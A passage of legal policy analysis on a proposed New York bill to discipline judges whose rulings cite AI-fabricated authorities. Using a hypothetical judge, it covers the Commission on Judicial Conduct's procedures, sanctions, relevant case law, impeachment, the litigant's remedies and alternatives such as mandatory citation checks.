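*Judiciary Law Article 2-A* lets the New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct subpoena witnesses and documents, question people under oath, and ask any court or state agency for information. In a case about invented law, the Commission would want earlier drafts of the order and any AI prompts the court system's tools had saved. If Ellery's clerk used a chatbot on his own phone, the best evidence might be his testimony, which the Commission can compel even though it can't discipline clerks.

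The Commission can also require Ellery to appear, with a lawyer if she wants one. If it decides the case warrants a hearing, it serves her with formal charges, and she has 20 days to answer. In 2025 the Commission authorized charges against 23 judges.

The Commission can appoint a referee to run the hearing. The referee must be a lawyer, but not a judge or a member of the Commission or its staff. Ellery can call witnesses and cross-examine the Commission's, and the Commission must give her any evidence in her favor at least five days before the hearing. The Commission must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the charge is more likely true than not. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for proving a crime, but the Commission would still need evidence of what Ellery knew. If she and the administrator agree on the facts, they can skip the hearing with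 the Commission's approval.

At least eight members must take part in a decision to bring charges or impose discipline, and six must agree. Since only four members are judges, at least two of those six must be non-judges.

Many cases end before a vote because the judge leaves office. Powelson reports that 20 judges resigned in 2025 while facing complaints. One of them, town justice Richard Snyder, had said everyone who came before him was guilty. He promised never to seek judicial office again.

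### What stays confidential

The complaint, the investigation and the hearing are all confidential unless the judge asks to make them public. A page on confidentiality from the New York State Commission on Judicial Conduct lists only 14 judges who have done so since 1978, the most recent in 2012. If the Commission decides that a judge deserves public discipline, it releases its findings and the record of the case. Otherwise, it tells the homeowner how it resolved the complaint but releases nothing to the public.

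This secrecy protects judges from baseless accusations. But if the Commission dismissed a complaint about a fake case, other judges might never learn how the case got into the order. The federal judges Neals and Wingate explained their errors in letters that a senator then published, but a New York judge's explanation to the Commission could stay confidential.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Acts to Strengthen Judicial Accountability and Transparency* describes another bill, S4398, that would make proceedings public once the Commission charges a judge. It would also let the Commission continue a case against a judge who retires while facing charges.

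### Sanctions and review

The Commission can admonish a judge, censure her or remove her from office. Admonition and censure are both public reprimands, and censure is the more serious. Removal bars the judge from holding another judicial post in New York. The Commission can also retire a judge whose disability prevents her from doing the job.

Hinchey's bill seems to add no penalties, since Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission would use its existing constitutional authority. That authority doesn't include fines, so a judge who adopted the fake cases from the LeTennier foreclosure in an order would pay nothing, although the lawyer who cited them had to pay $5,000. The Court of Appeals can suspend a judge, normally with pay, while it considers removing her.

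From 1978 to early 2026, the Commission publicly disciplined 994 judges. Tembeckjian counts 359 censures, 291 admonitions, 185 removals and 159 permanent resignations. The Commission also sent about 1,860 confidential letters of caution, so private warnings have been much more common than any public sanction. In 2025 it publicly disciplined 25 judges, 15 of whom lost their posts or resigned permanently.

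A judge has 30 days to ask the Court of Appeals to review the Commission's decision. No other court can review it, according to Mondaq's *2025 annual report of clerk of the court of appeals*. The Court of Appeals examines both the facts and the law, and can reduce, cancel or increase the sanction. A judge who contests a censure therefore risks removal. The Judiciary Law gives the homeowner no equivalent right to review if the Commission dismisses the complaint.

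### When a legal error becomes misconduct

Appeals courts routinely correct legal errors without anyone disciplining the judge. But the Court of Appeals has held that a legal error can also be misconduct, and the errors in its leading cases have usually been serious.

The rule goes back to *In re Reeves* (1984), in which the New York Court of Appeals removed a Rensselaer County Family Court judge. The court later explained that his errors were fundamental, that he kept repeating them, and that he would not admit they were wrong.

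In *Matter of Jung (State Commn. on Jud. Conduct)* (2008), the New York Court of Appeals removed David Jung, a Family Court judge in Fulton County. Jung argued that he had at most made legal errors, but the court said that "a pattern of fundamental legal error" may be serious misconduct. He would not have people brought from jail to their own hearings unless they asked, and the summons did not mention this requirement. He then ruled against them for failing to appear and sentenced them to more time in jail. He also refused to assign lawyers to people who applied more than two weeks after their first appearance, including a mother who could not read. After an appeals court ruled against him, he issued a press release defending his policies.

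The New York Court of Appeals went a little further in 2018 with *In the Matter of Terrence C. O'Connor*. It removed a Queens judge who had twice struck a witness's testimony and dismissed the case because a lawyer kept saying "okay" after the answers. O'Connor had also ordered parties to pay legal fees without hearing from them first. The court said that legal errors can be misconduct even when they don't affect a fundamental right, particularly if the judge willfully disregards the proper administration of justice.

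O'Connor relied on *Matter of Richter*, a 1977 decision by an earlier disciplinary court. The judge in that case had sentenced a defendant without his lawyer present, but realized the mistake, canceled the sentence and resentenced him properly later the same day. The disciplinary court found no misconduct because the error was inadvertent and harmless. The Court of Appeals distinguished O'Connor's errors, which had caused the parties to lose money or their cases and which he had never corrected.

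None of these judges cited invented law, so their cases are only a rough guide to what would happen to Ellery. Her single false quotation is not a pattern, and she was not stubbornly following a policy. The Commission could still charge her under the existing duty to be competent, and these decisions don't rule out treating one error as misconduct. But she could reasonably argue that her mistake should be handled on appeal. S.10741 would greatly weaken that argument, because one material fabrication would be enough if she was reckless.

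### What the Commission would have to weigh

The Post-Journal reports that the bill would require the Commission to consider several circumstances, including how many authorities were fabricated, how material they were, whether they affected the result, what checking procedures applied, what training the judge had received, and whether the judge repeated the error or promptly corrected it. The reports don't mention a scale tying these circumstances to particular sanctions. The Queens Daily Eagle reports that the punishment would vary from case to case.

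Most of this list resembles what the Court of Appeals already considers. Repetition counted against Jung, and prompt correction saved the judge in *Richter*. The factor on checking and training is more specific to AI and would let the Commission distinguish a judge whose sensible procedure failed once from a judge who had no procedure.

The hardest question is likely to be whether the fabrication affected the result. Ellery might say that the homeowner would have lost anyway because real decisions also required prompt notice. To test that, the Commission would have to work out how a judge should have ruled on the real law, which is normally an appeals court's job. If the homeowner had already appealed, the Commission could rely on the appeals court's answer. Otherwise, it would have to do something very close to reviewing the ruling, even though it doesn't review rulings.

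Ellery's case would be mixed because there was only one false quotation, but the whole dismissal depended on it. A censure would seem plausible if she had completed the court system's AI training and then left the order in place after the homeowner pointed out the false quotation. If she had withdrawn the order that afternoon, an admonition or a private letter would seem more likely.

Removal would be unlikely for a first offense. The Court of Appeals reserves it for "truly egregious circumstances," and it repeated in O'Connor's case that even "extremely poor judgment" is not enough. A judge who knowingly invented a precedent, or who kept issuing orders full of fake cases after several warnings, would be much more likely to be removed.

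A judge who refused to explain how a fake case got into an order could also face harsher punishment. Judge O'Connor argued that his conduct in court would normally have earned only a censure, but the Court of Appeals counted his repeated failure to cooperate heavily against him.

### Impeachment and other ways to remove a judge

The Court of Appeals can publicly admonish or remove a judge when it reviews the Commission's decisions, and the constitution lets the legislature remove judges without involving the Commission. The Queens Daily Eagle is therefore wrong to call the Commission the only authority in the state that can publicly admonish or remove a judge. *How NY’s judicial conduct commission's work led to the arrest of a Brooklyn judge*, another article in the newspaper, calls it the only state agency with this power, which is closer to the truth.

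The New York State Senate's *Removal of certain judges and justices, by legislature* (2014) and the New York State Senate's *Court for the trial of impeachments* contain the main alternatives:

| Route | Which judges | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | All judges of the Unified Court System | Six members; the judge can seek review by the Court of Appeals |
| Vote of both houses | Court of Appeals judges and justices of the Supreme Court (New York's main trial court) | Two-thirds of all members of each house |
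| Senate vote | Judges of most other courts, such as Family Court and New York City's courts | The governor must recommend removal; two-thirds of all senators |
| Impeachment | Most judges, but probably not town and village justices | A majority of the Assembly, then two-thirds of the impeachment court members present |

A judge whom the Court of Appeals has suspended over a felony charge also loses her office if a conviction becomes final.

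Hinchey's bill mentions impeachment as the route for disciplining a judge. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission could send a misconduct finding to the Assembly, which would then decide whether to impeach. The Judiciary Law already requires the Commission to refer some matters to court administrators, prosecutors or the governor, but not to the Assembly.

Impeaching Ellery would require the votes of 76 of the Assembly's 150 members. She could not work as a judge from the time the Assembly sent its charges to the Senate until she was acquitted. The senators, the judges of the Court of Appeals and the lieutenant governor would try her. If they convicted her, they could remove her and also bar her from every state public office, whereas removal through the Commission would bar her only from being a judge.

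The referral would probably matter very little in practice. The law on impeachment trials limits them to "willful and corrupt misconduct in office" (New York State Senate, *Its jurisdiction*, 2014). Recklessness doesn't fit that description well, and even a judge who knowingly cited a fake case might not have been corrupt. The law also exempts justices of the peace and justices' courts, old names that probably cover today's town and village justices.

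The Assembly can also impeach a judge without a referral, and it could read the Commission's findings once they were public. It has seldom impeached anyone. The New York State Assembly's *Memorandum of Law* (2021) found at least five impeachments in the state's history. Four went to trial, and two of those ended in conviction. The fifth ended when the judge resigned. The memorandum concludes that a resignation probably ends the process, so a judge who expected to lose could resign first.

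### What happens to the ruling

If the Commission censured Ellery, her dismissal of the homeowner's suit would still stand. The homeowner would have to go back to court to get it reversed, and would have much less time to do so than the Commission has to investigate.

The quickest remedy is a motion for reargument, which asks Ellery to reconsider the order on the ground that she overlooked or misunderstood the law. A missing quotation is a good reason to file one, and a judge who has just learned of it has a strong incentive to fix the order. The homeowner must file within 30 days of being served with the order and notice of its entry in the court's records. The homeowner can't appeal a denial of the motion.

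An appeal of the dismissal itself has the same 30-day limit. Asking for reargument doesn't extend it, so a careful lawyer would file a notice of appeal while waiting for Ellery's answer. The appeals court can reverse the dismissal without deciding whether she was reckless or whether anyone used AI, as the Georgia court did in the *Shahid* divorce. It can also uphold the dismissal if real decisions support it.

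The homeowner might also ask the court to vacate (cancel) the order. New York's civil procedure rules allow this for reasons that include newly discovered evidence and the other side's fraud or misconduct. The misconduct ground would fit well if the roofer's lawyer had put a fake case into an order he drafted. It would not fit if Ellery's own AI tool had made up the quotation, because the roofer did nothing wrong. The homeowner would then have to rely on the court's general power to vacate an order in the interest of justice, which is less certain to succeed.

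Jung's cases show that these remedies are separate from discipline. Three of the people he jailed won release by challenging the legality of their detention in another court. A fourth got Jung to vacate his order. The fifth, Nickie Smith, did not appeal or ask Jung to vacate the order in that case, and left jail only after making a payment.

He had jailed them in 2005. The Commission charged him in December 2006, and the Court of Appeals removed him in October 2008. If the homeowner waited that long for a finding against Ellery, the deadlines for reargument and appeal would probably have passed years earlier. The Commission's public record might help with a motion to vacate, especially if it showed that the roofer's lawyer had supplied the quotation, but the court could still deny it.

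## Is the bill needed, and would it work?

Hinchey has argued publicly for S.10741, and the Commission says only that it is reviewing the text. No bar association, judges' association, legal scholar or court official seems to have taken a position in the bill's first three weeks. The most useful arguments therefore come from older disputes over similar rules for lawyers or from analysis of the bill's reported wording.

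### The case for the bill

Hinchey mainly argues that New York should have a clear rule before a judge harms someone. Without one, judges would have to learn the standard from the first case the Commission brought. The Commission has built up precedent by deciding allegations of misconduct, as the lawyer Richard Emery explains in *Demystifying the Operations of the Commission on Judicial Conduct*. That works well for familiar problems, such as judges who lose their temper in court. But Judge Ellery apparently can't learn from any published decision whether a false quotation in her order would be left to the appeals court or could threaten her career. A statute could settle that before she signs the order.

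The bill would also put the responsibility on the judge, who is best placed to prevent the error. Ellery decides who checks a draft, how they check it, and whether she reads it before signing, even though she can't stop language models from inventing cases or lawyers from citing them. A clerk can't easily insist on another hour of checking when the judge wants the order out by five o'clock.

Equal treatment is another argument for the bill, since New York's courts already punish lawyers for citing fake law. Judges issued sanctions or warnings over filings with false citations, quotations or other information in at least 13 state cases in the year to February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Six of those cases involved people without lawyers. Law360's *New York Court Censures Attorney For AI Misuse In Texas Federal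 Court* (2026) reports that a New York appeals court also censured a lawyer whom a Texas judge had reprimanded for AI errors. It would be hard to defend a system in which judges could fine lawyers for citing fake cases but face no consequences for citing them in their own orders. The judge's mistake is arguably worse, because an order can grant what a brief only requests.

Treating judges and lawyers equally would support a stricter bill than Hinchey's. Paykin explains that a New York lawyer who signs a paper certifies that it is not frivolous, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer can break that rule just by failing to check. Under S.10741, by contrast, the Commission would have to prove that a judge was at least reckless. But courts don't always seek discipline for lawyers. In *Cassata*, the Suffolk County case over a brief allegedly written by AI, the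 court described troubling ethical lapses but concluded that they didn't warrant a disciplinary investigation, according to the New York State Bar Association.

The last argument is about public trust and the spread of invented law after a judge adopts it. Joseph, Hollander & Craft, a law firm, points out that litigants must pay their lawyers to deal with a false citation in a ruling, and that other courts may rely on it if nobody notices. A fake case in a brief usually affects only that lawsuit. But if Ellery writes in an order that *Keller* bars any notice after 90 days, another lawyer can cite her order for that rule, and anyone who checks the citation will find a real order that states it.

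### Can the Commission already punish this?

The bill probably duplicates existing law. The Commission can already discipline judges for misconduct, and the conduct rules require them to be competent. Paykin makes a similar objection to A.8546, the bill that would make lawyers disclose their use of AI. He lists six existing rules that a New York court could use against a lawyer who filed a brief like the one in *Mata v. Avianca*. One of them, a law on deceiving a court that he traces back to 1275, allows triple damages. Courts elsewhere have also disciplined lawyers without a special statute. Colorado, for example, suspended a lawyer for a year and a day under its ordinary professional rules. Paykin wasn't writing about judges, but the same reasoning suggests that Hinchey's bill repeats existing law.

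The court system's treatment of lawyers is the best reply to the objection that a specific rule is pointless. In January 2026, its AI committee said that a lawyer already certifies, by "the act of signing the paper", that it contains nothing fictitious (Bloomberg Law, *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys*, 2026). Five months later, the court system still adopted Part 161, which spells out the same duty for AI-assisted papers. Courts had already enforced lawyers' general duties many times, while the Commission doesn't seem to have publicly disciplined any judge for citing invented law. If a specific rule was still worth having for lawyers, it is hard to call one pointless for judges.

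The bill would also make it harder for Ellery to argue that a single mistake of law is a matter for appeal. But creating a specific offense could weaken the general rules. If Ellery was careless but not reckless, her lawyer could argue that the legislature chose to punish only reckless or deliberate false citations, so the Commission should no longer discipline her under the duty of competence. Nobody has raised this publicly, but any competent defense lawyer would. Hinchey could prevent this argument with one sentence preserving the Commission's powers under other rules. News reports don't mention such a sentence.

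### May the legislature define judicial misconduct?

A judge facing charges under S.10741 might argue that the courts, not the legislature, write the rules of conduct for judges. No one seems to have made this objection to the bill yet, but the state constitution gives it some support.

The key text is the New York State Senate's *Judicial office, qualifications and restrictions* (2014), a section of the state constitution's article on the courts. It covers most full-time judges, including those of the Court of Appeals, the Supreme Court, Family Court and New York City's courts. These judges are "also" subject to rules of conduct that the chief administrator of the courts issues with the approval of the Court of Appeals. The section does not give the legislature an equivalent power over them.

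The section treats other judges differently. For district, town and village courts, and city courts outside New York City, the legislature prescribes the restrictions on judges, and the courts' own rules must be "not inconsistent with laws". An opponent of the bill could rely heavily on this contrast to argue that the legislature was deliberately given power over judges' conduct only in the lower courts.

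The reply is that "also" adds a source of rules without excluding others. A state legislature can generally pass any law that the constitution doesn't forbid, and nothing in this section forbids statutes about the conduct of higher judges. New York already has some. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Judicial Ethics in New York State* notes that the Judiciary Law covers matters such as when a judge must step aside from a case and whether a part-time judge may practice law. These are helpful but imperfect precedents for Hinchey, because they concern which cases a judge may hear and what other work she may do. S.10741 would punish her for the contents of an opinion, which is much closer to the core of her job.

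The constitution's section on the Commission also gives the bill some support. According to the New York State Senate's *Commission on judicial conduct* (2014), the Commission hears complaints "in the manner provided by law", and its procedure is also set by law. The legislature therefore has a fairly strong claim to tell the Commission what circumstances to consider. Its claim to define misconduct is weaker, because the constitution leaves the word undefined and the Commission and the Court of Appeals have filled in the meaning case by case. The main disciplinary statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, repeats the constitution's grounds for discipline almost word for word. S.10741 would go further by declaring that a particular act is misconduct.

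The Court of Appeals could avoid a clash by treating the new offense as strong guidance about what deserves discipline, while keeping the final decision for itself. A 2014 opinion by Judge Rivera hints at this approach, since it based the Commission's power to investigate on both the Judiciary Law and the constitution. But that case was about investigating misconduct, not defining it.

On this reading, the bill would probably survive a challenge, though this is less certain for the higher courts than for the lower ones. If the Court of Appeals struck it down only for the higher courts, the rule would, oddly, still apply to town and village justices, who write few opinions, but not to the judges who write most of them.

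The court system could adopt Hinchey's rule without legislation. The chief administrator could add it to the existing conduct rules if the Court of Appeals approved. Hinchey might reasonably object that the courts could later weaken the rule just as easily.

Politicians could also use the rule against judges they dislike. In March 2026, Republican legislators filed a misconduct complaint against Chief Judge Rowan Wilson, who had called the state's sentencing laws "stupid" and urged people not to vote for judges who disagreed with him on sentencing, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly and Senate Republican Judiciary Committee Members File Misconduct Complaint* (2026). Critics saw his remarks as improper advocacy, while supporters saw them as clear, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top NY Judge’s ‘Stupid’ Sentencing Remark Draws Ethics Complaint*. Legislators can already complain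 about judges without S.10741, but the bill would give them something new to look for. They could run years of a judge's opinions through an AI citation checker and send the Commission everything it flagged, including the many false alarms such tools produce.

Concern about the Commission's effect on judges predates AI. In 2007 a task force of the New York County Lawyers' Association set up a subcommittee to recommend changes to the Commission's procedures that would promote judicial independence. The existing safeguards are fairly good. Legislative leaders appoint too few of the Commission's members for those appointees to discipline a judge on their own. The bill's exclusion for good-faith interpretation would also help. The provision for referring misconduct to the Assembly invites the most political pressure. It adds very little, since the Assembly can already impeach judges, so Hinchey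 could drop it without weakening the bill much.

### Would judges avoid AI, or hide their mistakes?

Judge Lebovits, writing for the New York State Bar Association, compares generative AI to online legal research, which critics also attacked decades ago before it became normal. He wasn't discussing S.10741, but his comparison suggests that judges could lose a useful tool if fear of discipline kept them from using AI. The bill would not punish AI use by itself, but a judge worried about discipline might still avoid it.

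Some of that caution would be welcome. The court system already advises against using general chatbots for legal research, and a judge who stopped using them that way would lose little. But banning AI from her chambers would not stop lawyers from citing fake cases to her.

Judges might also write less. Citing fewer cases leaves fewer chances to cite a fabricated one, and an oral ruling from the bench may not count as an adjudicative writing. The parties would then get less explanation and have less to challenge on appeal. This is speculation, and appeals courts would probably object, since they need to know why a trial judge ruled as she did.

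The more serious risk is that judges will hide their mistakes. Suppose Ellery discovers a week after dismissing the homeowner's suit that the quotation from *Keller* is false, and neither side has noticed. Probably nothing will happen to her if she stays silent, while correcting the order and explaining why would create the best evidence against her. Under the reported wording, a prompt correction would count in her favor but would not excuse a material fabrication.

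Paykin notes that in federal court, a lawyer who checks carefully and promptly withdraws or corrects a bad filing can defeat a request for sanctions. He criticizes A.8546 partly because it has no such protection. Hinchey could add a similar protection for judges. A judge who didn't know the authority was fake could avoid a misconduct finding if she corrected the ruling and explained the correction to the parties before anyone complained. The protection should not apply if the ruling had already caused harm that a correction couldn't undo, such as an eviction.

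Some reckless judges would go unpunished, but the homeowner would surely rather get the lawsuit back within a week than see Ellery censured in two years.

### Can the Commission prove recklessness when staff wrote the draft?

The bill would often be hard to enforce, because a judge who trusted a reliable clerk has a good defense. It could therefore fail in cases like the two federal ones that inspired it.

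Hinchey's supporters could answer that the number of judges punished is the wrong measure of success. If judges set up proper checks so they could defend themselves later, the bill would prevent errors even if the Commission never brought a case. That is a fair answer, but it depends on judges believing that they would get into trouble for having no checks. A judge might instead conclude that the less she knows about how her clerk works, the harder it is to call her reckless.

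Hinchey's bill could close that gap by borrowing from the rules for lawyers, who, Paykin points out, are responsible for supervising AI tools much as they supervise assistants who aren't lawyers. The bill could define recklessness to include issuing a ruling without any reasonable procedure for checking its authorities. The Commission would then focus less on Ellery's state of mind and more on what happened in her chambers. She would be safe if her clerk had secretly evaded a sensible procedure, but she could not use her ignorance as a defense if she had no procedure at all.

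This would make the bill much tougher. Some judges who had never thought about the problem would count as reckless, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. A part-time town justice with no clerk would also need a simpler procedure than a judge with a full staff. But the change would give every judge a clear instruction, which is what Hinchey says she wants.

### Have sanctions stopped lawyers from citing fake cases?

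Punishment has not clearly changed how lawyers behave, so their record gives little reason to expect it to work on judges. Judge Castel's sanction in *Mata* made news in 2023, yet Charlotin has recorded more than 2,000 cases involving fabricated material worldwide. In February 2025, 20 months after *Mata*, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers from Morgan & Morgan, a very large injury firm, for citing eight fabricated cases. Paykin reports that the firm's own AI tool produced them.

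Some lawyers don't check their citations even when a sanction is imminent. Ropes & Gray describe a New York case in which a plaintiff asked for sanctions over invented citations, and the defendants' lawyers opposed the request with a brief that contained more of them. The defense first "vehemently" denied using unvetted AI, but later admitted that an AI tool had helped write the earlier brief and that nobody had checked the later one because the lawyers considered it "a minimal matter". In the LeTennier foreclosure, too, most of the fake citations came after the bank had complained.

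Sanctions may still deter some lawyers despite these stories. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started checking every citation wouldn't appear in Charlotin's database, which records only failures. Lawyers' use of AI has also grown since 2023, so the share of AI-assisted filings with fake cases could have fallen even as the number of them rose. Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. They may never have heard of *Mata*, and Bloomberg Law reports that New York judges aren't imposing big fines on them.

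The number of new cases fell during 2026, but Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. Separating the effect of sanctions from that of better tools would require comparing lawyers who use similar tools in courts that punish fake citations heavily and in courts that don't. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

Judges might respond to the threat of punishment better than lawyers do. There are far fewer of them, and the Commission could reach nearly all of them with one well-publicized decision. A public censure would badly embarrass most judges, and an elected judge could lose her next election because of it. Judges also have no client pressing them to find a helpful case.

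On the other hand, a judge is less likely than a lawyer to be caught, because the winning side has no reason to report errors in a ruling. Punishment would also come much later. The appeals court fined LeTennier's lawyer in the same appeal where the fake cases appeared, while the Commission can take years. The Commission also disciplines few judges publicly (25 in 2025), so some may not feel very threatened.

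A judge could also avoid discipline by resigning. Law360 reports that once a judge has resigned, the Commission can continue only if it seeks a permanent ban from office, and that it has 120 days to do so. Removal would be unlikely for a first false citation, so resigning would in effect end most cases under S.10741. Few judges would give up their careers to avoid a censure, but one who already planned to retire soon might. S4398, the bill to open up disciplinary proceedings, would partly close this gap.

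The evidence from lawyers suggests that the bill would help only modestly. The threat of discipline works best against deliberate choices, but most false citations get into rulings because nobody notices them. The bill's main benefit would probably be to prompt judges to set a standing procedure for checking citations in their chambers.

### Would mandatory checks or disclosure work better?

Discipline would not undo the homeowner's loss in court, but checking the citations before Ellery signed might have prevented it. The court system could require such a check without waiting for Hinchey's bill. Under the state constitution, the chief judge can set statewide standards and administrative policies with the approval of the Court of Appeals.

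The legislature could probably require checks too. It keeps its traditional power to regulate court proceedings and can delegate its power over practice and procedure to the courts, according to the New York State Senate's *Regulation of jurisdiction, practice and procedure of the courts* (2014). Required checks might be easier to defend in court than a definition of misconduct, because a rule about what must happen before a judge issues an order looks more like procedure.

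A useful rule would go beyond the current AI policy by covering every authority in a ruling, including those copied from a lawyer's brief, and by requiring a short record of who opened each one. The time needed depends on how many authorities the rule covers. If a judge issues 300 written rulings a year, each citing ten authorities, and each check takes five minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of a clerk's time. Checking only the three most important authorities in each ruling would take 75 hours. Careful chambers already do much of this work, so the rule would mostly add work for those that don't.

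A tired clerk can sign the record of a mandatory check without opening the cases. The bill would help here, because a judge who knowingly skipped a required citation check would have a hard time denying that she was reckless. Mandatory checks and the bill would work better together than either would alone.

Disclosure looks less promising. New York's AI committee rejected it for lawyers, and Paykin reports that federal judges have mostly retreated from it. By February 2024, about 16 percent of federal district and magistrate judges had issued some kind of order on AI, but most have since withdrawn their orders, narrowed them or let them lapse. Canada's Federal Court has kept a narrower rule, which requires parties to declare AI use only when the tool created content, not when it suggested changes.

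All those rules concern papers that the parties file. Disclosure by judges has a more basic problem, because a judge can't disclose AI use she doesn't know about. By his own account, Judge Neals didn't know that his intern had used ChatGPT. In the Georgia divorce, the fake cases apparently came from the husband's lawyer. A disclosure rule would probably have caught neither error, and it would have encouraged losing parties to attack sound rulings just because a judge had used AI to tidy up a paragraph.

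A judge could instead certify that someone in her chambers had opened the authorities her ruling depends on and confirmed that they support it. This would apply no matter who wrote the draft or which tool they used, and it would resemble what New York already expects of lawyers. No one seems to have proposed it for the state's judges. The Commission would also find it easier to decide whether anyone had opened *Keller v. Boyd* before Ellery signed the order than whether Ellery had been reckless.
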